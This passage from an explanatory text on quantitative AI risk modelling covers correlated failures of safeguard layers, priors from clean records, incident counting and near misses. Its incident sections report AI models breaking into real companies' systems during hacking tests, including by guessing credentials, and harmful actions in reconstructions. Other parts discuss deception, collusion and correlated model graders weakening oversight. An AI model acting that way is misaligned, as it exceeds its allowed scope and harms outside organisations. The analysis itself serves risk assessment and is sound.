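The covariance is the average product of the two layers' deviations from their own means. On hard payments, both miss rates are 45 percentage points above average, which contributes 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.45. On the other payments, both are 5 points below average, which contributes 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05. These add up to 2.25%, the gap between 2% and 4.25%.

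Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so deliberately different components can in theory do better than independent ones. If the reviewer missed only 2% of the payments that are hard for the filter and 22% of the rest, the average miss rate would still be 20%, but joint misses would fall to 1.1%. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches a similar conclusion for hardware, where operating environments vary instead of inputs.

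The covariance is also zero if one layer performs equally well on every case, however much the other layer's performance varies. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) uses this fact to analyse a nuclear reactor's protection system. A retailer could come close to such a layer by phoning customers about a random 80% of payments, provided that a call always reveals the truth. This check would miss 20% of hard payments and 20% of easy ones.

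Hard cases matter more as layers are added. Ten filters with the miss rates in the table would let through 0.55^10, or about 0.25%, of hard payments and almost none of the others. That is about 1 in 4,000 of all attempts, compared with 1 in 10 billion under independence. Eckhardt and Lee found a less extreme gap for programs that vote. Under their assumed distribution of difficulty, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and a designer would need 17 programs to get the failure rate of a majority vote below 1 in a billion. Under independence, five would be enough.

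Voting also has a limit that a chain of barriers does not, because adding reviewers reduces misses only up to a point. Suppose the retailer hires more reviewers with the miss rates in the table and blocks a payment only if most of them object. Each reviewer is wrong on 65% of hard payments, so a large panel would nearly always vote the wrong way on those. The panel's overall miss rate would fall to about 9% with 11 reviewers, then rise towards 10% as more joined.

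### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If the retailer knows only the two averages, it can still calculate limits. Both layers cannot miss a payment more often than the better layer misses it alone, so joint misses cannot exceed 10%. At the other extreme, the 10% that the filter misses and the 20% that the reviewer misses might never overlap, which gives a lower limit of zero. In general, for miss rates a and b,

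max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b)

For the refund agent, this allows anything from 0 to 100 losses per million tasks. At 100, the reviewer catches nothing the filter missed, so the layers' separate averages are not enough to show that hiring the reviewer prevents any losses. The sum-of-doubts rule for safety cases comes from the same kind of bound.

More information narrows the range. If the retailer has good reason to rule out negative covariance, the lower limit rises to 2%. Bishop and colleagues reduce the upper limit when an assessor knows how one layer's miss rate varies but has only an average for the other. In their reactor, engineers could estimate hardware failure rates for fewer than 20 types of emergency, but had only one overall failure rate for the software. In the worst case, as many software failures as possible fall on the type of emergency where the other channel's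 hardware is weakest, then on the next weakest, and so on until all the software failures are assigned.

Suppose the retailer knows that the filter misses 55% of hard payments and 5% of others, but knows only the reviewer's average miss rate, 20%. In the worst case, the reviewer misses every hard payment, which accounts for half of the reviewer's misses, and the other half are among the remaining payments. Joint misses are then 0.10 × 55% + 0.10 × 5%, or 6%. This limit is much more useful than 10%, but it holds only if the two layers fail independently within each group. If some hard payments are much harder than others, the true rate of joint misses could exceed 6%.

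### Evidence from programs and language models

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested independence directly. Students at two US universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on the same million random test cases and compared its results with a trusted reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the tests.

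Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Some programmers made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so a common teacher cannot explain all the shared failures.

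The excess is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one fairly small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that application. Littlewood and colleagues report that in the same experiment, groups of three programs that voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups did worse than some individual programs. Other controlled experiments also found that redundant programs were more reliable on average.

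The same question applies to language models, since developers often use one model to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On the second, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

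Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models even when their developers and architectures differed. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also accounts for the probabilities models assign to each answer. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both studies predate the models of 2026, but their results give little reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

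These agreement rates cannot replace the covariance in the refund calculation, because Kim and colleagues measure only how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The retailer needs to know how often both layers are wrong. If both layers can only approve or block a payment, each payment has only one possible wrong answer, so the agreement rate would always be 100%.

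Their study of hiring comes closer. Twenty models rated how well candidates' résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues measured each model's errors by subtracting human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Part of this may come from the human ratings, because one unusually harsh rating makes every model look too generous to that candidate. In a simulation, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. However, some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject.

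Dung and Mai compare seven safety techniques with seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The techniques include training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The failure modes include early deception by the model, collusion between models, and dangerous generalisation, where good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

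In their comparison, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model) have the same six failure modes. Training on human feedback has five of those six. Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Debate and representation engineering (directly changing a model's internal activity) make a better pair because they share only dangerous generalisation.

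Dung and Mai's analysis is exploratory and based on arguments from the literature. They did not measure how often the techniques fail together. Their table and text also disagree in places. In the table, they mark iterated amplification (training a model on tasks that a human has broken into simpler parts) as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Even a perfect table would not provide a joint failure rate, which also depends on how likely each condition is and how often it defeats each technique. A single shared failure mode can therefore matter more than several separate ones. For example, if dangerous generalisation had a 5% chance of occurring and always defeated both debate and representation engineering, the two would fail together at least 5% of the time.

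### Assessments that repeat one another

When the benchmark, red team and audit all passed the refund agent, multiplying their likelihood ratios reduced the probability of a flaw from 10% to 0.9%. Suppose instead that the red team and the auditors had rerun the benchmark's tasks and were certain to get the same result. After the benchmark passed the agent, they would pass it too, whether or not it was flawed, so each of their passes would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the benchmark's ratio of 0.44 would change the probability of a flaw, reducing it to 4.7%, about five times the retailer's estimate of 0.9%.

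Real assessments may overlap only partly. Suppose the red team passes 75% of the flawed agents that passed the benchmark, instead of 50%, and the auditors pass 60% of the flawed agents that passed both, instead of 30%. Sound agents still pass each assessment 90% of the time. Passing all three assessments then reduces the probability of a flaw to 2.7%.

A blind spot shared by all assessors limits how far passed assessments can lower the probability of a flaw. Suppose 10% of agents are flawed, and one in five of those has a flaw that no assessor looks for. These agents, 2% of the total, pass as often as the 90% that are sound. However many assessments an agent passes, the probability that it is flawed cannot fall below 2/92, or 2.2%.

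Using language models to grade other models creates a similar problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. When the grader and the graded model made the same mistake, the grader marked it correct. Each grader therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. The retailer should give less weight to a pass from a grader made by the agent's developer, and should check a sample of the grader's marks against verified answers.

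### When varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers of science have long held that evidence from varied sources supports a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of evidence from one source. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, showed that this is not always true when nobody knows whether the sources are reliable. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

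Suppose a new audit tool has a 30% chance of being reliable, and 10% of agents are flawed. The retailer can get two flags by running one tool twice or by running two tools whose reliability is independent.

| Share of agents an unreliable tool flags | Probability of a flaw after two flags from one tool | After one flag from each of two tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 23% | 28% |

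In this model, a working tool is always right. If unreliable tools rarely flag anything, two flags from one tool are strong evidence that it works, whereas flags from two tools each support the reliability of only one of them. If unreliable tools flag half of all agents, two flags from one tool are much weaker evidence that it works. So two flags from separate tools are stronger evidence of a flaw than two from one tool whenever the probability that a tool flags a flawed agent is above 50%. That probability is 33.5% in the first row of the table and 65% in the second.

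The same rule applies when passes are used as evidence that an agent is sound. Sound agents pass the benchmark 90% of the time, so varied assessments should be better. The benchmark's pass rates fit the model if the benchmark has a 50% chance of being reliable and passes 80% of agents when it is unreliable. Two passes from that benchmark would leave a 4.2% probability that the agent is flawed, compared with 2.1% after two passes from separate benchmarks with the same pass rates.

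The case for using one tool twice also assumes that an unreliable tool makes independent errors on each run. If its errors are fixed, so that it always gives the same result for a given agent, a second run adds no information. The 95% in the table would then fall to 52%, while two separate tools would still give 91%. Fixed errors seem more plausible for assessors based on language models, given how often different models choose the same wrong answer. Using different tools is therefore safer for the retailer.

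### Layers that share an uncertain rate

Layers can also be linked by what the retailer does not know. Suppose it installs two filters built in the same way and believes that they have the same miss rate, p, with the prior Beta(2, 18). Suppose too that all payments are equally hard, so that once p is known the filters fail independently. The probability that both miss a payment is then p², and its mean is

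E[p²] = (2 × 3) / (20 × 21) = 1.43%

The mean of p is 10%, and squaring it gives 1%. The mean of p² is 43% higher than that because large values of p raise p² by more than small values lower it. The calculation resembles Eckhardt and Lee's, but here the variance comes from the retailer's uncertainty about one rate rather than from differences between payments.

The error grows quickly with the number of layers. For ten such filters, the mean of p^10 is about 5 in 10 million, around 5,500 times the result of multiplying ten means of 10%. Most of that average comes from the small chance that the whole design is poor.

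Testing can reduce this kind of dependence. If the retailer tests either filter on 50 planted payments and the filter misses one, the prior for both filters, including the untested one, becomes Beta(3, 67). The mean of p² is then 0.24%, which is 31% above the squared mean. Enough test data would almost eliminate this gap, but it would not remove the covariance caused by hard payments.

### Including dependence in the estimate

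A Bayesian network can represent a common cause as a parent of the layers it affects. For the refund agent, a node for "hard payment" would have arrows to the filter's and the reviewer's decisions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends Bayesian networks for capturing dependence between events, and criticises methods that assume independence between safety arguments. The network gives the correct 4.25%, but needs five numbers instead of two: the share of hard payments and each layer's miss rate on hard and easy payments. The modeller also has to know what makes payments hard. Any common cause left out of the network still makes the layers dependent within each type of payment.

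A simpler method uses a common-cause fraction, the share of a layer's failures that come from a condition that defeats every layer at once. If this accounts for 30% of the filter's misses and the remaining misses are independent, joint misses come to about 4.2%. The method needs only one extra number, but joint failures are usually too rare to estimate it well, and a fraction borrowed from another system may not apply. Small fractions matter in large stacks. If a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten techniques in Dung and Mai's example, the stack would fail at least 1% of the time, making it no better than the single technique it was meant to improve on.

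Modellers can also use a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one with a chosen form of dependence. A common version gives each payment a hidden score for each layer, with the scores drawn from bell curves that have a chosen correlation. A layer misses the payment if its score passes a threshold. For the filter and the reviewer, a correlation of about 0.38 between the scores reproduces the 4.25%.

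Copulas can also link uncertain rates. If the filter's miss rate has the prior Beta(2, 18), the reviewer's has Beta(2, 8), and the correlation between them is 0.5, the mean joint miss rate is 2.4%, compared with 2% if the rates were independent. This holds even if the layers fail independently once their rates are known. But someone has to choose the copula as well as the correlation. Two copulas can give the same answer for a pair of layers and very different answers for ten, and there will rarely be data on ten simultaneous failures to show which is right.

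Bounds avoid these choices but may be too wide to support a decision. The retailer might accept 20 losses per million tasks but not 100. It can then ask whether narrowing the range would cost less than adding another safeguard.

Designers can also try to make the layers fail on different cases. Airbus used separately developed software versions in its A320 family. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which separate teams could otherwise all inherit.

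The most direct remedy is to test the layers together. The retailer could plant 1,000 harmful payments and send the reviewer only those that pass the filter, about 100. If the layers were independent, the reviewer would miss about 20 of them. With the hard payments in the table, the reviewer would miss about 42, a difference the test would usually detect. The retailer can measure the combined miss rate this way without knowing why the layers fail together, as long as the planted payments include the right proportion of hard ones.

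Joint testing takes many trials when safeguards are very good. If the filter missed only 1 payment in 1,000, the retailer would have to plant 100,000 payments for 100 to reach the reviewer. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor who cannot test a system's internal layers separately needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 trials, and engineers completed such a test for the software protecting the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

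Repairing the layers after a test can change their dependence. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make individual programs more reliable but less diverse. Suppose the retailer fixes half of each layer's misses on ordinary payments and none on hard ones. The product of the average miss rates falls from 2% to 1.0%, but the joint miss rate falls only from 4.25% to 3.7%. The joint rate is now 3.6 times the product, up from about twice, so the retailer can't reuse its old correction for dependence and needs to test the repaired layers together.

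## Priors from few or no recorded incidents

Planted payments test the safeguards under conditions that the retailer chooses. The operating record provides evidence about the loss rate with real customers. Suppose the refund agent has completed 10,000 tasks and nobody has recorded an unauthorised payment.

Dividing harms by tasks gives a rate of zero, which is a poor forecast. An agent that caused 20 losses per million tasks would have a clean record of this length 82% of the time, and one that caused 100 per million would do so 37% of the time. The record rules out high rates but barely distinguishes between the low rates that matter to the retailer.

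### Estimates from a clean record

| Method | Estimated losses per million tasks | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harms divided by tasks | 0 | none |
| Rule of three | none | 300 |
| Uniform prior | 100 | 300 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 50 | 190 |

After n tasks with no harm, the rule of three sets the 95% upper limit on the harm rate at 3/n. If the harm rate is p, the probability of n clean tasks is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in such a limit means that if the true rate were above it, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, which would require a prior.

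The rule requires a very long record without failures for very safe systems. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that should cause no more than one death in 10 billion miles. Supporting that figure would take 30 billion miles without a death. When they wrote, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads.

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all harm rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. It therefore puts a 90% probability on rates above 10% and only 0.1% on rates below 1 in 1,000, which anyone who had watched the agent work for a day would reject. After 10,000 tasks without harm, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 10001), with a mean of 1 in 10,002.

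A prior that is flat for the incident rate p is not flat for its logarithm or for the odds, so two assessors who both claim to know nothing can disagree if they use different scales. The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that gives the same answer on any scale, so he made the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much one trial reveals about p. For a yes-or-no trial, this information is 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives the prior Beta(½, ½). After 10,000 trials with no incidents, it becomes Beta(½, 10000½), with a mean of about 5 in 100,000.

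An assessor could instead spread the prior evenly over the powers of ten. This requires a lowest possible rate, or the total probability would be infinite. After 10,000 clean tasks, the estimate is 25 losses per million tasks with a floor of 1 in a million, and 9 per million with a floor of 1 in a billion. The retailer cannot use the record to choose between these floors, because 10,000 clean tasks would be almost certain at either rate.

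The choice of prior matters most when no harms have been recorded. A uniform prior adds one imaginary harm to the record and Jeffreys' prior adds half of one, but the difference between them matters little once there are real harms to count.

| Harms in 10,000 tasks | Raw rate per million | With Jeffreys' prior | With a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
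| 10 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,100 |

With no harms, the posterior mean is close to a/n, where a is the first parameter of the Beta prior. Further clean tasks lower both estimates, but the uniform prior's estimate stays twice as high as the other. Zhao and colleagues warn that convenient priors often contain assumptions the assessor does not hold, and that conclusions are very sensitive to them when there are no failures.

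The probability that the next 10,000 tasks will also be clean is 50% with the uniform prior and 71% with Jeffreys'. The retailer's separate tests of its three layers gave an estimate of 6.0 losses per million tasks, and were about as informative as a direct record of 200,000 tasks. If the retailer uses those results as its prior, the clean record lowers the estimate only to 5.7, and the probability of another 10,000 clean tasks is about 95%. A reference prior such as Jeffreys' is a reasonable default for someone without such tests, but this retailer would be discarding most of its evidence by using one.

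### Events per year

Some harms are easier to count by the year than by the task. Suppose the agent has run for six months without a loss above $10,000. If such losses occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the number in t years follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of k losses is (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!.

The matching prior is the Gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), which has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and a mean of a/b. After k events in t years, the distribution becomes Gamma(a + k, b + t), so a works like a number of earlier events and b like the years it took to observe them.

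Jeffreys' prior for this model has a = ½ and b = 0. After six months without a large loss, it gives an expected rate of one large loss per year. That is hard to believe as a forecast, but six months of data cannot support a much lower rate without outside knowledge. If comparable agents had suffered one large loss in four years of combined operation, the retailer could start from Gamma(1, 4). Updating on the six months would give Gamma(1, 4.5), an expected 0.22 large losses per year. If the agent's workload varies a lot over the year, the retailer should count tasks instead of months.

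### Flat priors on the parts of a model

Suppose an analyst lists ten possible causes of a harm, any one of which is enough, and gives the probability of each a uniform prior because nothing is known about them. Each cause then has a mean probability of 50%. If the causes are independent, the probability that none occurs is 0.5^10, so the mean probability of harm is 99.9% before anyone has looked at the system. If the harm instead required ten independent steps, the same priors would give 0.1%. For the harm to have a mean probability of 50%, each of the ten alternative causes would need a mean of only 6.7%.

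De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, when they estimated the probability that a European supply spacecraft would explode on re-entering the atmosphere. Their model has 11 basic causes, including battery faults and leftover propellant, joined only by OR gates, so any one of them is enough to cause an explosion. Uniform priors on the causes put the mean probability of an explosion at 0.9995, while the true value in their simulation was 0.171. They report that the posterior mean fell on average to 0.269 after one simulated re-entry, 0.188 after five and 0.169 after 20.

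Data cannot correct the priors quickly under this model. One re-entry without an explosion turns each uniform prior into Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3, which makes the probability of an explosion 1 − (2/3)^11, or 98.8%. That probability falls to 82% after five such re-entries and to 40% after 20. An explosion during any of them would raise these figures.

The printed rule for the simulation is probably at fault. It moves each probability on a log-odds scale but leaves out the factor p(1 − p) that converts the prior to that scale. Leaving it out has the same effect as dividing each prior by p(1 − p), which removes the imaginary observations that a uniform prior should add. A smaller test in the same paper supports this explanation. For a cause that occurs 2% of the time, a uniform prior and 40 complete observations should give an average posterior mean of 4.3%, but the paper reports 2.1%.

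The result for the real spacecraft looks wrong for the same reason. All five vehicles re-entered without exploding, and De Persis and colleagues report that this lowered the engineers' estimate of the explosion probability from 17% to 10%. But the engineers' prior was narrow, carrying about as much weight as a record of 137 flights, so five flights without an explosion should have lowered the estimate only to about 16.5%. Such a run would not be surprising even at a rate of 17%, since it would occur 39% of the time.

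Flat priors on parts therefore take more data to overcome than the study suggests. If the refund agent had ten possible causes of loss, each with a uniform prior, 10,000 clean tasks would leave an estimate of 1,000 losses per million. That is ten times the estimate from a uniform prior on the loss rate itself, because each of the ten priors acts like one imaginary loss. Giving each cause the prior Beta(0.1, 1) would lower the estimate to about 100. An analyst who splits one cause into several should split its prior too, or the estimate will rise just because the diagram is more detailed.

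### What incident records leave out

Touzet and colleagues recommend updating AI risk models as new incidents, evaluations and red-team results arrive. Public incident lists are an awkward source for such updates. The AI Incident Database, from which CORTEX took its likelihood ratings, collects user-submitted reports, mostly from the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically finds news articles and groups those about the same event. Both depend on press coverage, and neither counts the times a system worked properly.

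Underreporting also weakens a private record. If the retailer learns of only 20% of unauthorised payments, the probability of a clean record is (1 − 0.2p)^10,000, which is almost the same as (1 − p)^2,000 when p is small. The 10,000 tasks then provide about as much evidence as 2,000 tasks with full reporting. The estimate from a uniform prior rises from 100 to 500 losses per million, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1,500.

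Usually nobody knows the reporting rate. Suppose it is either 5% or 35% with equal probability, which keeps the average at 20%. With a uniform prior on the harm rate, the estimate rises to about 1,800 losses per million tasks. A clean record is more likely when the reporting rate is low, so it raises the probability of the 5% rate from 50% to 88%. The retailer could measure the reporting rate by staging unauthorised payments and counting how many reach the log. It could also have staff thoroughly check 2,000 random tasks, which would provide as much evidence as the whole record would at a 20% reporting rate.

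Public incident records rarely include a denominator, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six runs, or about 43 per million, models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic counted these as three incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so a record based on victims' complaints would have missed those intrusions.

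Anthropic later reported that its first review had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious. With this larger denominator, the rate is seven runs in 481 million, or about 1.5 per 100 million. That is almost 3,000 times lower than the first rate, although the models' behaviour had not changed. Most of the transcripts came from settings where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. To predict what a model does when a test environment is accidentally open to the internet, an assessor would need the number of runs in environments that were open.

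Records also differ in what they count as an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a voluntary guide from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines an "SI (super intelligence) control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's policies or controls. Unauthorised financial transactions can qualify. Actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions do not, because the guide treats them as instructed. A log of control incidents would therefore leave out about 30% of the refund agent's attempted payments, even though the retailer loses the same money.

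An incident list may also count a guessed password and a deleted database as one entry each, despite their difference in severity. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop recommended common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents. Until such formats exist, a total of entries from different sources has no clear unit.

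### One testing partner, several incidents

Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities for several AI developers. OpenAI then disclosed a similar incident, and Meta followed in August. Irregular called Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

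*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) separates these cases from OpenAI's better-known incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even without that incident, which had a different cause, the disclosures give several possible totals.

| What counts as one event | Number |
|---|---|
| A fault at the testing partner | 1 |
| A developer affected | 4 |
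| An incident, with Google's test counted once | 7 |
| An incident, with each company that Gemini entered counted separately | 9 |

Suppose an insurer treats these as one year's record and uses Jeffreys' prior for a Poisson rate. Counting one event gives an estimated rate of 1.5 per year, with a 95% credible interval from 0.1 to 4.7. Counting nine gives 9.5 per year, with an interval from 4.5 to 16.4. The probability of a year without an event is 35% in the first case and 0.14% in the second. The second interval is narrower relative to its estimate because the calculation wrongly treats the nine events as independent.

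The insurer should count one event when estimating how often a testing company leaves an environment open by mistake. To learn how AI models behave once that has happened, it can use the individual runs, but only alongside the runs in the same environment that caused no trouble. A model of total losses needs both a rate of faults and a distribution for the number of incidents per fault. One known fault provides very little evidence about that distribution.

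Even the claim of a single fault is not entirely settled. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one issue in one evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two companies may simply use "scenario" differently, since one configuration error could affect several fictional exercises.

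Irregular says it has fixed the problem, which makes this particular fault less likely to recur. Removing the incidents from the record for that reason would be a mistake. Developers usually repair the cause of a known incident, so an assessor who deleted every repaired fault would eventually have a clean record for almost any system.

### Late disclosures

Gemini's test took place in May 2026. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only in September, after a newspaper report, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. ETV Bharat reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped by itself. Anthropic's earliest incidents became public after three to eight months.

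An assessor who counted public reports at the end of June would have found none of these incidents, although at least three had already happened. A count at the end of July would still have missed Google's. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed lapse, so a comparison of developers that summer would have made Google look unusually safe. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular declined in early August to say whether the problem had affected other clients, so the total may still be incomplete.

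Reporting delays make recent months look safer than earlier ones. The assessor can correct for this by weighting each period by the share of its harms expected to have been reported by now. Suppose the retailer's 10,000 tasks were spread evenly over four months, and the expected shares are 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, from the earliest month to the latest. The record then counts as 2,500 × 1.9, or 4,750 tasks. With a uniform prior, the estimate is about 210 losses per million tasks instead of 100.

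Reports also arrive in bursts. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so part of the rise in reports that summer came from developers looking harder. A trend line fitted to disclosure dates would wrongly show this as a rise in the rate of incidents.

### Borrowing from similar systems

With so little data on one system, an assessor can use the records of others. A hierarchical model gives each system its own harm rate but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution. The assessor estimates the mean and spread of that distribution from all the systems together.

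Suppose similar refund agents cause an average of 0.4 losses per 10,000 tasks, or 40 per million. If their rates are close together, the common distribution might be Gamma(8, 20), counting in units of 10,000 tasks. Updating on the retailer's clean record gives Gamma(8, 21), which has a mean of 38 losses per million tasks. If most agents cause almost no losses and a few cause many, the distribution might be Gamma(0.2, 0.5), which has the same mean as Gamma(8, 20). The same update then gives Gamma(0.2, 1.5), with a mean of 13 per million. The clean record lowers the estimate much more in the second case because it suggests that this agent is one of the many that cause almost no losses.

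HiBayES, a framework that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, applies hierarchical models to AI test results. These results often fall into groups, such as several runs of one task or several tasks within one subject, and an evaluation may have fewer than 20 data points. A hierarchical model uses data from all the groups to estimate each one, without treating them as identical.

Hierarchical models still depend on the choice of prior. If the retailer has only three comparable agents, all with clean records, the data provide almost no information about the mean or spread of the common distribution, so the assessor's prior for these two quantities determines the result.

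The method also assumes that nothing known in advance sets the new system apart from the rest of the group. A change of model may break this assumption. In a simulated reconstruction of one incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three come from one developer, yet the older model's record would have been a poor guide to the newer ones. To account for a major update or a move to another environment, Zhao and colleagues use separate but related failure rates for before and after the change.

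A simpler option is to discount the older record. If the previous version of the refund agent completed 100,000 clean tasks, the retailer could count them at a tenth of their weight by raising their likelihood to the power 0.1. Adding the new agent's own 10,000 tasks makes 20,000, and a uniform prior then gives 50 losses per million tasks. The retailer can estimate the discount from data only if there are records from other pairs of versions to compare.

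### Near misses

Near misses are more common than harms, so they can provide information sooner. The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For the retailer, an example would be an unauthorised payment that the filter misses but the reviewer stops.

Suppose the log of 10,000 tasks contains two such payments and the reviewer caught both. An earlier test of the reviewer gave a Beta(5, 25) posterior for the miss rate, and the two catches update it to Beta(5, 27), with a mean of 15.6%. Multiplying 2 in 10,000 by 15.6% gives an estimate of about 31 losses per million tasks, although no loss has occurred. The estimate holds only if the log is complete and the reviewer is as careful in daily work as in the test.

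The number of near misses can fall because a safeguard has become less effective. In the original example, 100 unauthorised payments per million tasks reach the reviewer, who stops 80 and misses 20. If the reviewer became tired and missed 60, recorded near misses would halve to 40 while losses tripled. A retailer that watched only the near misses would think the system had improved.

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar difficulty with disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of the disengagement rate useful for planning, but argue against basing safety decisions on its trend. The relation between disengagements and crashes can change as the software, the roads and the drivers' habits change. An assessor who wants to use near misses needs to estimate how often they turn into harm and check that this proportion stays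 stable.

### From tests to rare behaviour

A test of 1,000 customer messages may produce no unauthorised attempt, even though an attempt is almost certain among the million messages that customers later send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues try to predict such cases. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even when the probability is too small for the behaviour to appear in a few runs. They then measure how the highest probabilities in the sample rise as they add queries, and extrapolate to the much larger number of queries expected in use.

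Suppose the riskiest of 100 test messages has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an unauthorised attempt, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If every tenfold increase in messages continued to raise the highest probability a hundredfold, it would reach 1 in 1,000 among 10,000 messages and 1 in 10 among 100,000. The retailer would therefore have reason for concern before seeing any attempts. Beyond 100,000 messages, the increase must slow because a probability cannot exceed 1.

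Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their method gets more information from each test than counting failures does, but it needs test queries that resemble real ones. If customers learn what persuades the agent and change their messages accordingly, the highest failure probabilities may rise much faster than forecast.

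The extrapolation also fails if the test leaves out the condition that triggers the behaviour. Anthropic says that before its incidents it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. More runs of the old tests would not have supplied that condition. Reconstructing the incident afterwards helped only partly, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% rate to real systems.

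## Priors from expert judgement and the most cautious prior

When neither tests nor similar systems can narrow down a rate, assessors ask experts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert among 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Twenty years without such an epidemic would hardly help to distinguish these two rates, because that outcome has a probability of 94% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. A prior for such a risk therefore has to come almost entirely from judgement.

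### The IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, which the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. SaferAI uses a variant called IDEA, named after its four steps:

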